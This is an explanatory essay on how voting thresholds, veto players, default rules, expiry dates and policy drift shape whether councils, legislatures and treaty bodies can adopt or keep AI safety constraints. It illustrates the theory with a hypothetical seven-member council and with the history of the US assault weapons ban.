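# How voting thresholds and veto points affect whether governing bodies can adopt AI safety constraints

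## Decision rules, vetoes and the two directions of a threshold

A decision rule is how a group turns its members' separate wishes into one decision that binds them all. In parliaments, treaty conferences and company boards, the rule usually sets a threshold, which is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied thresholds, mostly in relation to taxes, constitutions and trade. The same theory applies to AI safety constraints, which are binding rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on developing or using an AI system. For example, a constraint might bar companies from releasing a new model until an outside laboratory has tested it.

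The bodies that could adopt such a constraint decide in different ways. Standards bodies, in which experts and national delegations write technical specifications, decide by consensus. Most European Union laws need the approval of both the national governments, voting in the Council, and the European Parliament. In the United States, a federal bill must pass both chambers of Congress, and the president can veto it, while each state can pass its own laws. Some treaty bodies, which are made up of the governments that have joined an agreement, vote, while others act only when no member objects. An AI company can bind itself through its board, a trust or its charter.

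### From a simple majority to a veto

In a council of 100 members who all vote, a *simple majority* rule requires 51 votes to adopt a proposal. A *supermajority* rule requires more, such as two-thirds (67 votes) or three-quarters (75). Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the General Assembly admits a new member state by a two-thirds majority and decides ordinary questions by a simple majority.

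*Unanimity* means that all 100 must vote in favour. The best-known case is the seventeenth-century Polish parliament, the Sejm, where a single noble could end the session and void everything it had done. In a book review for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger notes that most people now blame this right for the nobles' downfall, but doubts that a weak government is the worst way to fall.

Every threshold implies a *blocking minority*, the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal. In the council of 100 it is 50 members under a simple majority, 34 under two-thirds, 26 under three-quarters and one under unanimity.

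*Consensus* is looser than unanimity because nobody has to vote yes. A proposal passes unless someone objects, and bodies differ on what counts as an objection. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), one formal objection from any member present is enough to block a decision. Van den Bossche, in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*, reports that in February 2025 a few members blocked a request by 66 others to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into the WTO's treaty framework. Standards bodies use a softer definition. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, describes general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and adds that this need not mean unanimity. A lone objector who could block a WTO decision may therefore be unable to block a standard,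 and somebody has to judge whether the objector is important enough and the opposition sustained enough.

All of these rules count members equally. Often, though, a change needs the agreement of particular people or bodies, however many others support it. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls these *veto players* and gives the US president, the House of Representatives and the Senate as examples. Constitutions create some veto players and party politics creates others, such as the parties in a coalition government. Requiring several veto players to agree can have the same effect as a high threshold, even where each decides by simple majority. The political scientist Adam Przeworski calculates that if voters elect two chambers in even slightly different ways, a bill needs supermajority support to guarantee that it passes both.

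A *veto point* is a stage of the procedure at which opponents can stop a proposal, such as a referendum that follows a parliamentary vote. *Political Arenas* (Immergut, 1990) shows why these stages deserve as much attention as the opponents. It compares attempts in France, Switzerland and Sweden to introduce national health insurance and control doctors' fees. In all three countries, doctors with private patients wanted to keep the state out of private practice. The French profession looked the weakest, with estimates of union membership ranging from under 40% to over 60%, while well over 90% of doctors in each of the other two countries belonged to a single association. But Swedish doctors had the least success, because they had no veto point to use except at one specific moment. Opponents in Switzerland could win a referendum, and opponents in France had a fragmented parliament that passed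 very little.

This evidence covers only three countries and one profession, so it doesn't establish a general rule. It is still a good reason not to use the size of the industry's lobby to predict whether an AI constraint will be adopted. Immergut also points out that a formal stage of decision-making is not always a real veto point. When one disciplined party holds both the government and a stable majority in parliament, parliament lacks the votes to overturn a government decision, although the next election may change that.

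### A majority of what?

Vermeule (2005) argues in *Absolute Voting Rules* that "a majority" is an incomplete decision rule because it does not specify what the majority is a majority of. The base can be all members, the members present, or only those who vote. In one of Vermeule's examples, a body of 100 members decides by simple majority, and 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 do not vote. The proposal fails if the base is all members and passes if it is those who vote. If the base is the members present, the proposal fails if the 40 non-voters were in the room and passes if they were absent.

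| Majority counted over | The 40 abstain in the room | The 40 stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Those voting | Passes, 40 of 60 | Passes, 40 of 60 |
| Those present | Fails, 40 of 100 | Passes, 40 of 60 |
| All members | Fails, 40 of 100 | Fails, 40 of 100 |

When only votes cast count, an abstention does not affect the result. When all members count, it works as a "no", because the proposal needs a fixed 51 votes. The vote of 40 to 20 would also have met a two-thirds threshold among those voting, so in this example changing the base from votes cast to all members does more to stop the proposal than raising the fraction from half to two-thirds. Someone who reads only the fraction in a body's rules will misjudge whether the proposal passes.

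Bodies differ in how they count abstentions, and some use more than one method. The General Assembly treats abstainers as not voting. In the EU's Council, an abstention counts as a vote against under the qualified majority rule, which is based on both states and population, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. Under unanimity, an abstention does not block a proposal, as the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* explains, so the Council's rule is milder than strict unanimity. WTO consensus is milder still. Only a member that is present and speaks up can object, so silence and absence both help the proposal.

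The base also changes how members behave. Vermeule observes that if all members count, a member can help defeat a measure by staying away, without openly opposing it, and can plead illness or other business afterwards. Jeremy Bentham had already condemned absence from a vote as a way to dodge responsibility. Vermeule is more forgiving, because a legislator who escapes notice may also escape pressure from narrow interest groups. A legislator might, for example, miss a vote on an AI safety rule to avoid either opposing it publicly or annoying a large local employer by supporting it.

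On the other hand, counting all members guards against a small group winning because others are absent. Suppose that only 51 of the 100 members turn up and they vote 26 to 25. If only votes cast count, the 26 win, even if all 49 absent members would have voted the other way. A small, well-organised group could then lift a safety constraint when attendance is low, or impose one that most members reject.

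### Why a high threshold works in both directions

A high voting threshold makes it hard to change whatever rules are in force, so it can block a new safety constraint but also protect one that the body has already adopted. In a council of 100 members with a two-thirds rule, for example, it takes 67 votes to adopt or repeal a requirement for outside testing of AI models. If there is no such requirement and 60 members want one, they fail, and companies go on releasing models without the test. If the requirement is already in force and 60 members want to repeal it, they also fail, and it stays.

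Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A supermajority rule favours one of the options. In practice this is nearly always the status quo, which is whatever rule is in force when the vote takes place, or no rule if none exists.

Tsebelis argues that many veto players preserve whatever a country is used to, which in public finance means high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. He was answering some economists who had argued that divided governments run larger deficits. The vetoes explain why the budget stays where it is, but how it got there needs a separate explanation.

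People's opinions of a threshold therefore tend to follow their opinions of the status quo. In *Counting the Many*, a history of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg notes that people who lose under such a rule complain that it favours existing policy, while people who believe a majority has violated their rights ask for that protection. She would replace most supermajority rules with majority rule. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, finds her argument unstable because she accepts that people need some bias towards existing rules to plan their lives, then restores that bias by other means, such as a second majority vote after an interval. The objection seems fair but incomplete. A delay and a supermajority rule both slow change, but a majority can get past a delay by waiting, whereas it has to win more votes to reach a supermajority.

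New technologies such as AI tend to arrive before the rules written for them, so the first vote on a given AI danger will often take place with no constraint in force. A high threshold makes a constraint harder to adopt at that vote. If the constraint passes anyway, the same threshold makes it harder to repeal.

More constraints are not necessarily better, because a needless one can do harm. It can keep a useful diagnostic system out of hospitals, for example, and a high threshold for repeal can keep it in place long after most members have turned against it. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that unanimity best protects people from harms that others impose on them, and that supermajorities are second best when unanimous agreement takes too long. Douglas Rae replied that this holds only if suffering an unwanted rule is far worse than going without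 a needed one. He showed that simple majority does best if the two harms are equal. Voting theory cannot determine whether a missing AI constraint would do more harm than a needless one, because that depends on the constraint and the danger.

### What an assessor asks, in order

Five questions can help assess whether a given body can adopt or keep a constraint. Their order matters because the answers to the first two determine which side the threshold helps.

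1. What is in force? The answer may be a full constraint, a partial one or nothing. Until the assessor knows, a two-thirds rule is neither good nor bad news for the constraint.

2. What happens if the body takes no decision? Usually the rule in force continues, so the default (whatever applies without a decision) and the status quo are the same thing. They come apart when, for example, a temporary ban lapses on a fixed date, because then a failed vote to renew it ends it. Tsebelis admits in a footnote that "default" would be the more accurate word for what a proposal has to beat, and keeps "status quo" because the two mostly coincide.

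3. Who can block? The assessor works out the blocking minority for each vote, using the right base, and then lists every veto player and veto point between the first draft and a binding rule.

4. What do those people want? A veto that nobody wishes to use stops nothing. Tsebelis likens institutions to shells, whose effects depend on who occupies them, and argues that large changes become impossible when the veto players are many, far apart in their aims and each united internally. With some information about their positions, a simple numerical model can turn this into a prediction.

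5. Can the body change the decision rule itself, and by what vote? Vermeule distinguishes rules that a constitution or other higher law lays down from rules that a body chooses for itself. The General Assembly has some freedom here: a simple majority can add new kinds of question to the list that needs two-thirds. WTO members have less. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) points out that the organisation's procedural rules can set notice periods or refer a deadlocked matter elsewhere, but cannot alter the consensus standard, which stands in the treaty. Amendments often face the highest threshold of all. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, where an amendment needs 85% of the weighted votes and the United States alone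 holds enough to refuse. An amendment to lower the 85% would therefore need American consent as well.

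## Working out which constraints can pass

Political scientists predict votes by placing the members of a body, and the rules it might adopt, on a common scale. George Tsebelis's veto player theory, presented in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), uses this approach to compare how easily countries can change their policies. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies a similar approach to the US Congress. For one body voting on one question, the two theories involve the same calculation.

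Both assume that each member has an *ideal point*, the rule that member would choose if nobody else had a vote. The member votes for whichever of two rules is closer to that point. The *winset* of an existing rule is the set of proposals that can defeat it because enough members prefer them. If the winset is empty, the existing rule stays.

An ideal point can differ from a member's private convictions. *Revolving Gridlock* (Brady and Volden, 1998) describes how John Chafee, a Republican senator facing re-election in largely Democratic Rhode Island, went against his party's leaders in a 1988 vote on the minimum wage. An analyst predicting his vote would have had to consider pressure from his state as well as his own opinions about wages.

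### Seven members and no rule

A hypothetical council of seven rates AI constraints by strictness, from 0 for no rule to 100 for a complete ban. No rule is in force, and the members' ideal points are 10, 25, 40, 55, 65, 80 and 90.

For the member whose ideal point is 40, having no rule is 40 points from her ideal. She votes for a constraint of 70, which is 30 points away, and against one of 85, which is 45 points away. She is indifferent at 80, so she votes only for constraints below that. By the same reasoning, every member votes for any constraint below twice their ideal point. That limit is 20 for the most lenient member and 50 for the next. The four strictest members have limits above 100, so they would all vote for a complete ban rather than have no rule.

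The *pivotal member* is the one whose vote decides whether a proposal reaches the threshold. Members at the strict end of the scale are the first to support a strict constraint, so we can find the pivotal member by counting members down from 90 until there are enough votes.

- With a majority of four, the count stops at 55. That member is 55 points from having no rule and 45 from a complete ban, so a constraint of 100 passes.
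- With five votes, the count stops at 40, and the strictest constraint that can pass is just under 80.
- With six votes, the member at 25 is pivotal and the limit is just under 50.
- Under unanimity, the member at 10 is pivotal and the limit is just under 20.

A moderate at 55 would vote for a complete ban because the model assumes that members mind too much strictness exactly as much as too little. Tsebelis admits that real legislators may care which side of their ideal point a policy falls on, but keeps the assumption for simplicity. If the member at 55 minded excess strictness twice as much, the limit under a majority would fall from 100 to just under 82.5.

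The calculation also works when a weak rule is already in force. As long as that rule is below the pivotal member's ideal point, the limit is:

2 × (pivotal member's ideal point) − (existing rule)

Suppose the council needs five votes and has already adopted a constraint of 30. The member at 40 is now only 10 points from her ideal, so she rejects anything of 50 or more. The mild first rule has lowered the limit from 80 to 50. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik's lecture slides on Krehbiel's theory, makes the general point that a more extreme status quo allows a bigger change. A mild AI rule meant as a first step towards a strict one can therefore make the strict one harder to pass, although experience with the first rule might also change what members want.

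### Rules that no vote can move

The *gridlock interval* is the range of existing rules that no proposal can replace. A rule can become stricter only if enough members prefer a stricter one, and looser only if enough prefer a looser one.

Under the five-vote threshold, neither side has enough votes to change a rule set anywhere from 40 to 65. At 40 or higher, at most four members (55, 65, 80 and 90) want it stricter, and at 65 or lower, at most four (10, 25, 40 and 55) want it looser. The same count gives an interval from 25 to 80 with six votes and from 10 to 90 under unanimity. With four votes, the interval shrinks to the single point 55, the middle member's ideal point, because three members want a stricter rule and three want a looser one.

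| Votes needed | Strictest constraint that can pass from no rule | Gridlock interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 55 only |
| 5 | Just under 80 | 40 to 65 |
| 6 | Just under 50 | 25 to 80 |
| 7 | Just under 20 | 10 to 90 |

The intervals are more reliable than the limits in the middle column. To work out an interval, an assessor needs to know only which members want a stricter rule and which want a looser one, not how much they mind a rule that overshoots.

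Now suppose a constraint of 60 is in force. Under a majority of four, the members at 10, 25, 40 and 55 can loosen it. The member at 55 is 5 points from the existing rule and accepts anything above 50, so the new rule will be between 50 and 60. If the council needs five votes, those four members must also persuade the member at 65, and they fail because that member wants a slightly stricter rule. The three members who want to tighten the constraint also lack the votes, so it stays at 60.

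A five-vote council could also have adopted that constraint, because 60 is below its limit of 80. A six-vote council could not have adopted it, because its limit is 50, but it would protect a constraint of 60 if it inherited one.

### The same arithmetic in Congress

Krehbiel used pivotal members to explain why Congress so often fails to act. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill by keeping debate open (a *filibuster*). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. An earlier article, *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996), showed that supermajority procedures lead to gridlock in almost all conditions, whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

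Brady and Volden apply the method to the minimum wage, which was $3.35 an hour in 1989. They placed the preferred wage of the pivotal member for overriding a veto at $4.00. That member would have liked $4.65 no better than $3.35, since both are 65 cents away from $4.00, and would have liked anything higher even less. The pivotal member and everyone who wanted a higher wage would support a rise to at least $4.00, so Brady and Volden expected a result between $4.00 and $4.65. The Democrats first proposed $4.65, President George Bush supported $4.25, and the Senate voted for $4.55 that March. All three figures are within the range, but the range depends on where Brady and Volden placed a single legislator, so the example illustrates the method but is only weak evidence for it.

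Campaigners can also use the method to work out whom to persuade. In a 1999 article for business managers, also titled *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel calls last-minute lobbying of the whole Capitol "rarely effective and invariably wasteful". In the seven-member council, with no rule in force and five votes needed, moving the member at 40 to 50 raises the limit from 80 to 100. Moving the member at 10 to 20, or the member at 65 to 75, leaves the limit at 80.

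### Adding veto players

Suppose the council decides by a majority of four, and a second chamber, whose middle member is at 30, must also approve by majority. The council refuses to loosen any rule at 55 or below, and the second chamber refuses to tighten any rule at 30 or above, so no rule from 30 to 55 can be changed. If no rule is in force, adding the second chamber lowers the strictest constraint that can pass from 100 to just under 60.

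Tsebelis proves that adding a veto player can shrink the winset, the set of proposals that can pass, but never enlarge it.

Distance between veto players also tends to shrink the winset. If two veto players are at 40 and 50, a rule of 60 is too strict for both, and they can agree to loosen it. If the second moves from 50 to 90, the two want to change the rule in opposite directions, so it stays at 60.

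The third factor is cohesion, or how similar the members' views are when a veto player is made up of several people, such as a chamber of parliament. A chamber whose members all want the same thing accepts only what a single person with that view would accept, but when members disagree, different proposals can attract different majorities, so more of them can pass. Tsebelis measures this with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members into two halves. If the yolk has radius r and the existing rule is at distance d from its centre, every proposal that can pass by simple majority is within d + 2r of that centre. With d = 30, the limit is 30 for a perfectly united chamber and 40 for one whose yolk has a radius of 5. Cohesion has this effect only when there are at least two policy questions, because on a single scale with an odd number of members, the yolk is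 the middle member's ideal point and r is zero.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, points out that cohesion has the opposite effect under a supermajority rule. Suppose the seven-member council needs five votes, and the members at 40 and 65 move to 50 and 60. Starting from no rule, the limit on what can pass rises from 80 to 100, and the gridlock interval narrows from 40–65 to 50–60. Many bodies that could constrain AI require more than a simple majority, so agreement among their members makes change easier.

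Some veto players make no difference to what can pass. If the council needs five votes, and a second chamber with its middle member at 50 must also agree, the second chamber never blocks anything the council would pass. Everyone whose ideal point is on the proposal's side of the halfway mark between the existing rule and the proposal prefers the proposal. If two veto players are both on that side, so is anyone between them. Tsebelis says the outer players "absorb" the one in the middle, and proves that this holds for any number of policy questions.

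In France, for example, the president can refuse to sign government decrees, which matters little when the president belongs to the governing majority. When President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused, and the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament, where he had no veto.

An assessor can count veto players in three steps. The assessor first lists every body or person whose consent the rules require. Next, if a stable coalition controls one of those bodies, the assessor replaces that body with the coalition's parties. Finally, the assessor removes anyone whose ideal point is between those of the others. A long list of formal vetoes may contain only two or three that affect what can pass.

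### Members who never vote yes

Absences may also make the threshold higher in practice than it is in the rulebook. Tsebelis calculates that a proposal requiring a majority of all members needs two-thirds of those present if a quarter of the members are away, three-quarters if a third are away, and everyone present if half are away.

A party that votes against everything has the same effect. If there are six equal parties, the threshold is four, and one party always votes no, a proposal needs the votes of four of the other five.

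Which member refuses to take part also matters. Suppose the seven-member council needs four votes, and the member at 90, who wants the strictest constraint, boycotts the council because it can't enforce its rules. The four votes must now come from the other six members, so the pivotal member for a strict constraint is the one at 40 instead of the one at 55. The limit drops from 100 to just under 80, the same drop that raising the threshold to five would cause, so the strictest constraints can no longer pass. A boycott by the member at 10 would not have changed the limit.

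### What the model leaves out

The limits calculated above show the strictest constraint that can pass, which may not be the one that does. A lot depends on who sets the agenda. If one member can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, that member will choose whatever he or she likes best within the winset. Starting from no rule, the results for three possible proposers are:

| Proposer's ideal point | 4 votes | 5 votes | 6 votes | 7 votes |
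|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | Just under 80 | Just under 50 | Just under 20 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | Just under 50 | Just under 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Replacing the most lenient proposer with the strictest one changes the outcome by 80 points under majority rule, but by less than 10 under unanimity. Tsebelis likewise concludes that, in political systems generally, it matters less who chooses among the proposals that can pass when there are fewer of them. An assessor of a body with a low threshold should therefore find out who drafts the proposals and who decides whether they come to a vote. If only the member at 90 can propose, a constraint of 60 stays in place under majority rule even though four members would vote to loosen it.

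In Krehbiel's model, the middle member makes the first proposal, as in the second row of the table. Magazinnik notes that this assumes members can freely amend bills, and that the model's predictions could fail if the majority party controls the agenda.

Most real proposals also settle several questions at once. Suppose the council decides by majority and has a constraint with a strictness of 55, which nobody can change on strictness alone. The council rates the share of AI companies the constraint covers on a second scale, where it is now at 50. The members at 65, 80 and 90 would prefer coverage of 40, while the member at 40 would prefer 20. Someone proposes a strictness of 60 and coverage of 30. The three strict members gain on strictness and lose nothing on coverage, since 50 and 30 are equally far from 40. The member at 40 loses 5 points on strictness but gains 20 on coverage, so she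 votes with them and the proposal passes.

Tsebelis shows that if three members vote by majority on two questions, and their ideal points do not lie on a straight line, then whatever the existing rule is, some proposal can defeat it. Majority rule therefore loses the single safe point it has when there is only one question. Supermajority rules offer more protection because, even with several questions, there may be no proposal that can defeat the existing rule.

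Ganghof (2003) writes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that Tsebelis also assumes members give every question equal weight. If members care about different questions, even many veto players may agree easily, since each can give way on what matters least to them.

Members can also trade votes on separate bills. In 1988 the Senate Republican leader, Bob Dole, helped hold up the minimum wage bill while 25 of President Reagan's judicial nominees were waiting for Senate consideration. Brady and Volden report that he openly linked the two. An analyst who knew only what senators thought about wages would have missed part of the dispute. Tsebelis deliberately excludes such trades because allowing them could make almost any outcome acceptable, which would rule out systematic analysis.

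That is a reasonable choice for a general theory, but someone assessing a particular body should treat the limits as showing what can pass without a deal. In a six-vote council, the member at 25 might accept a constraint of 60 in return for support on export controls. In a five-vote council, opponents of an existing constraint of 60 might win over the member at 65 with a similar trade.

Side payments, which compensate members for accepting a proposal, work similarly. For example, supporters might cover the cost of testing for a member's local companies. Suppose supporters want a constraint of 80, there is currently no rule, and members value compensation in the same points as strictness. If five votes are required, the member at 40 is indifferent between the proposal and no rule, so a token payment is enough. If six are required, the member at 25 must also agree. That member is 25 points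 from no rule and 55 from the proposal, so they need a little over 30 points. Unanimity requires about 60 more for the member at 10. A higher threshold therefore increases the compensation needed to pass a strict constraint, but the constraint may still pass if its supporters have something to offer.

These calculations all require the members' ideal points, which nobody can observe directly. Ganghof and Schulze, in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, note that pure veto player theory assumes members have complete information and care only about policy. Errors in the pivotal member's ideal point are especially serious because the formula doubles them. If the member at 40 is really at 35, the limit under a five-vote rule is 70 instead of 80.

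Ideal points are also easy to fit to the result after the event. Ganghof cites a study of pension reform in Britain, where a powerful government made concessions that the theory did not seem to require. The study explained them by splitting the government into several veto players. Ganghof objects that an analyst with this much freedom can nearly always find a veto player explanation, and that the government might instead have learned more about the costs of its plan. An assessor can reduce this risk by recording each member's position before the vote, using speeches and earlier votes.

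Members may be unsure what a rule will do. Brady and Volden argue that legislators avoid uncertain changes while the public is content, but may embrace them when people think things cannot get any worse. After a serious AI accident, a council might likewise pass a constraint that its members would have rejected if they had known its consequences. Such a constraint may not last. Brady and Volden expect legislators to correct a law that turns out to be outside the gridlock interval, as Congress did when it quickly repealed a law on catastrophic health care passed in the late 1980s.

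An assessor who has no information about members' preferences can still count the coalitions that could pass a proposal. Seven members can divide into yes and no voters in 128 ways. A proposal passes in 64 of them (50%) if it needs four votes, 29 (23%) if it needs five, 8 (6%) if it needs six and 1 (under 1%) if it needs all seven. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, made the same calculation for three versions of the voting rule in the EU's Council, which then had 25 members. Under the rule in the Treaty of Nice, 3.6% of possible coalitions could pass a measure. A more permissive proposal would have raised this to 22.5%, and the compromise governments agreed in 2004 gave 10.1%.

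These percentages help compare rules, but they are not the chances that a measure will pass, because they treat every combination of countries as equally likely. Tsebelis acknowledges that a rule few coalitions can satisfy may still let many measures through if the countries in those coalitions nearly always agree.

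## Checking what happens when no decision is reached

The seven-member council started with no rule, so companies stayed free to build and release what they liked whenever its members failed to agree. Each extra vote needed to pass a constraint therefore helped its opponents. If a failed vote left a ban in place, a high threshold would help the ban's supporters. An assessor needs to know what happens when a vote fails before working out whom a veto helps.

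Companies may do as they like with most software until somebody restricts them, but they may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. A governing body can also adopt a restriction that expires on a set date unless members renew it. A constraint can also take effect on a set date, as with the EU's deadlines for AI companies, some of which lawmakers postponed.

### The same seven members, starting from a ban

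The members' ideal points are still 10, 25, 40, 55, 65, 80 and 90, but now a total ban (100) applies unless the council agrees on something else. The member at 90 is 10 points from a ban, so she accepts only rules stricter than 80. Under unanimity, a rule must therefore be stricter than 80 to pass. When the default was no rule, with the same voters and threshold, a rule had to be looser than 20 to pass.

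| Votes needed | Strictest rule that can pass if the default is no rule | Loosest rule that can pass if the default is a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | Just above 10 |
| 5 | Just under 80 | Just above 30 |
| 6 | Just under 50 | Just above 60 |
| 7 | Just under 20 | Just above 80 |

The default matters more as the threshold rises. Suppose the member at 55 makes the proposals. If four or five votes are needed, she gets a rule of 55 whether the default is no rule or a ban. If six are needed, she gets just under 50 when the default is no rule and just above 60 when it is a ban. Under unanimity, the two results are about 60 points apart.

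The drawback of a default ban is that, under unanimity, the member at 90 can keep a harmless product off the market, just as the member at 10 could keep a dangerous one on it when products were allowed by default.

### Constraints with an expiry date

In September 1994 the United States imposed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. People who already owned them could keep them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* explains. The sponsors accepted the time limit to win enough votes, according to NWPB's *The U.S. Once Had A Ban On Assault Weapons*. Even so, the ban got only 52 votes in the Senate, as Michigan Public (2019) reports.

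Opponents soon tried to repeal the ban. The House voted 239 to 173 for the repeal bill, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 958* (1996). But the Justice Department (1996) announced that President Bill Clinton would veto any repeal, and overriding him would have taken 275 of those 412 votes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the ban's author, also promised "the mother of all filibusters", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Assault on Weapons Ban* (1996). The Senate took no action, and the ban stayed in force.

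By 2004 the same veto points were working against the ban. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it for ten years, as Senator Edward Kennedy recalled that September in the Congressional Record's *Sacrifices of Our Military Men and Women* (2004). The extension was an amendment to a bill protecting the gun industry from lawsuits. The bill's sponsor then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate defeated it 90 to 8, according to CBS News' *Dems Win Shootout On Gun Bill*. House leaders never held a vote on an extension. President George W. Bush had said he supported the ban, but no bill reached him, and the ban expired on 13 September.

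A House majority could not end the ban in 1996, yet it lapsed in 2004 even though a Senate majority voted to extend it. If the law had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to pass a repeal bill in 2004, and the senators who voted for the extension could have defeated it. But the ban might never have passed without the time limit, so its sponsors may have had to choose between a ten-year ban and none. Reviving the ban has been even harder. The House passed a new one 18 years after the old one lapsed (Butler Eagle, *House passes semi-automatic gun ban after 18-year lapse*), but it did not become law.

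A known end date also gives companies time to prepare. Five days before the ban expired, Feinstein told the Senate that one manufacturer was giving rifle buyers a coupon for a free flash suppressor, a part they could not legally fit until the ban ended. An AI company facing a temporary ban on releasing some type of model could similarly train one during the ban and release it afterward.

The danger to a constraint comes from members changing their minds. Suppose the council needs five votes and adopts a constraint of 60, and the member at 40 later moves to 28. If the constraint is permanent, it survives, because the four members who want it looser still need the vote of the member at 65. If it expires, the council is back to having no rule. The member at 28 will vote only for rules below 56, so the supporters can't renew the constraint at 60.

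### Voting today on tomorrow's default

An expiry date can win votes from members who like a constraint now but worry about being stuck with it. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) analyses how this worry affects voting when circumstances keep changing and each decision stays in force until members agree on another.

Suppose two parties must both agree to any change, and an AI accident makes both want to halt the training of the largest models. The lenient party values the halt at 3 points this year. It expects to lose 1 point in each of the next five years, when things are calm again but the strict party refuses to lift the halt. The lenient party therefore votes against an open-ended halt, which is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to it, but would vote for one that expires after a year, which is worth 3.

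The strict party has a similar reason to be stubborn. It may sometimes want to suspend an existing constraint, perhaps to let companies fix a security problem quickly, but still refuse because it doubts that the lenient party would agree to restore the constraint afterwards.

These fears reinforce each other. The more often the parties expect to disagree, the more they care about which policy is the default, so each guards its preferred default more closely and they disagree more often. In a numerical example from an earlier draft, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), two players care almost as much about the next period as about the present one. Their preferences differ 34% of the time, but they vote differently 77% of the time. If players are patient enough and their preferences are far enough apart, they almost never agree on a change. The published article adds that very patient players can end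 up in gridlock even when they want nearly the same things.

The problem disappears under simple majority rule, because the same middle member, the one at 55 in the seven-member council, can both impose a constraint and lift it. If five votes are needed, the member at 40 decides whether a constraint passes, but she would later need the vote of the member at 65 to loosen it.

Making a constraint easy to adopt and hard to remove can backfire. Dziuda and Loeper give an example with three members and two policies, left and right. Under simple majority, left is in force 69% of the time. They change the rule so that a majority can adopt right but only all three members together can abandon it. If members considered only the present, left would be in force 55% of the time. Members who look ahead refuse to adopt right, and left is in force 99.96% of the time. The numbers depend on the members' preferences,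 and in this example the middle member leans left. Still, someone who wants an AI constraint to last should consider whether making it nearly irreversible will stop it from passing.

Dziuda and Loeper favour automatic expiry because members can vote for what they want now if today's decision doesn't set tomorrow's default. They prove that expiry works at least as well as letting decisions continue, provided the body chooses the best default for each set of circumstances. If it uses one default for all circumstances, expiry can work less well than letting decisions continue, though the difference is small in their example.

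Whether an expiring safety constraint is renewed depends a lot on who would suffer if it lapsed. British income tax expires every year unless Parliament votes for it again, but few governments would want to lose the revenue, so renewal is routine. AI companies, however, might welcome the end of a testing requirement. A drafter could reverse their incentives by putting the expiry date on the permission instead. If a licence to run a large model lasted two years, and the model had to shut down unless the licence was renewed, the company would need a decision to keep running it.

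Some members may also lose their veto. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) describes a model with three players, two of whom hold vetoes at any time. Each veto holder has a one-in-three chance of losing the veto in the next period, so the two may lock in today's policy even though circumstances could change. If all three players always hold vetoes, none has a reason to lock policy in. Adding veto players can therefore make policy easier to adapt, contrary to what Tsebelis's theory suggests. A party that expects to lose the next election may insist on a permanent AI constraint, while a party that is sure of keeping its veto might accept one that comes up for regular renewal.

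### Rules whose effect drifts

A rule that stays in force may have a different effect if the world changes and its text does not. This is called *policy drift*. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, study what a body with a supermajority rule can do about drift. One of their examples is an American tax rule that was intended to encourage investment in real estate and now lets private equity managers pay a lower rate of tax on their fees.

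An AI rule based on a fixed amount of computing power could become weaker or stricter as technology changes. Suppose a law requires outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of it. If better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, the law no longer covers those models. If computation becomes so cheap that ordinary business software passes the limit, companies must test products that nobody was worried about.

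A high threshold makes drift hard to correct. Suppose the council needs five votes, and new technology reduces the effect of its constraint from 60 to 45. Four members want to restore it, but the member at 40 does not, so nothing happens. If the effect falls to 30, she will vote to tighten the constraint, but only to just under 50. The council can't act until the constraint is quite weak, and even then can't fully restore it.

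Callander and Krehbiel argue that such a body does better to delegate the power to adjust the rule to an agency. A draft of the article (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) sets out the mathematics for two periods. In the model, each member's loss is the square of the distance between their ideal point and the rule's actual effect, so one large miss is worse than two misses half its size.

Suppose the council has a constraint of 50, and next year its effect will be either 40 or 60, with equal probability. No five members will agree to correct either result. The member at 40 loses 100 this year and either 0 or 400 next year, for an expected total of 300. If a regulator can rewrite the rule to keep its effect at 50, she loses 100 each year, or 200 in total. For the member at 65, delegation cuts the expected loss from 550 to 450. Every other member's expected loss also falls by 100, so all seven vote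 to delegate, although no five of them could agree on a different rule.

By Callander and Krehbiel's formula, the council would delegate to any regulator aiming between about 48.4 and 52.2, not only to one aiming at exactly 50.

The members could promise to correct the drift themselves, but whoever benefited from it would break the promise. Delegating the corrections to a regulator solves this because the council needs five votes to take that power back, just as it does to adjust the rule itself. The threshold therefore also stops the council from interfering when the regulator adjusts the rule.

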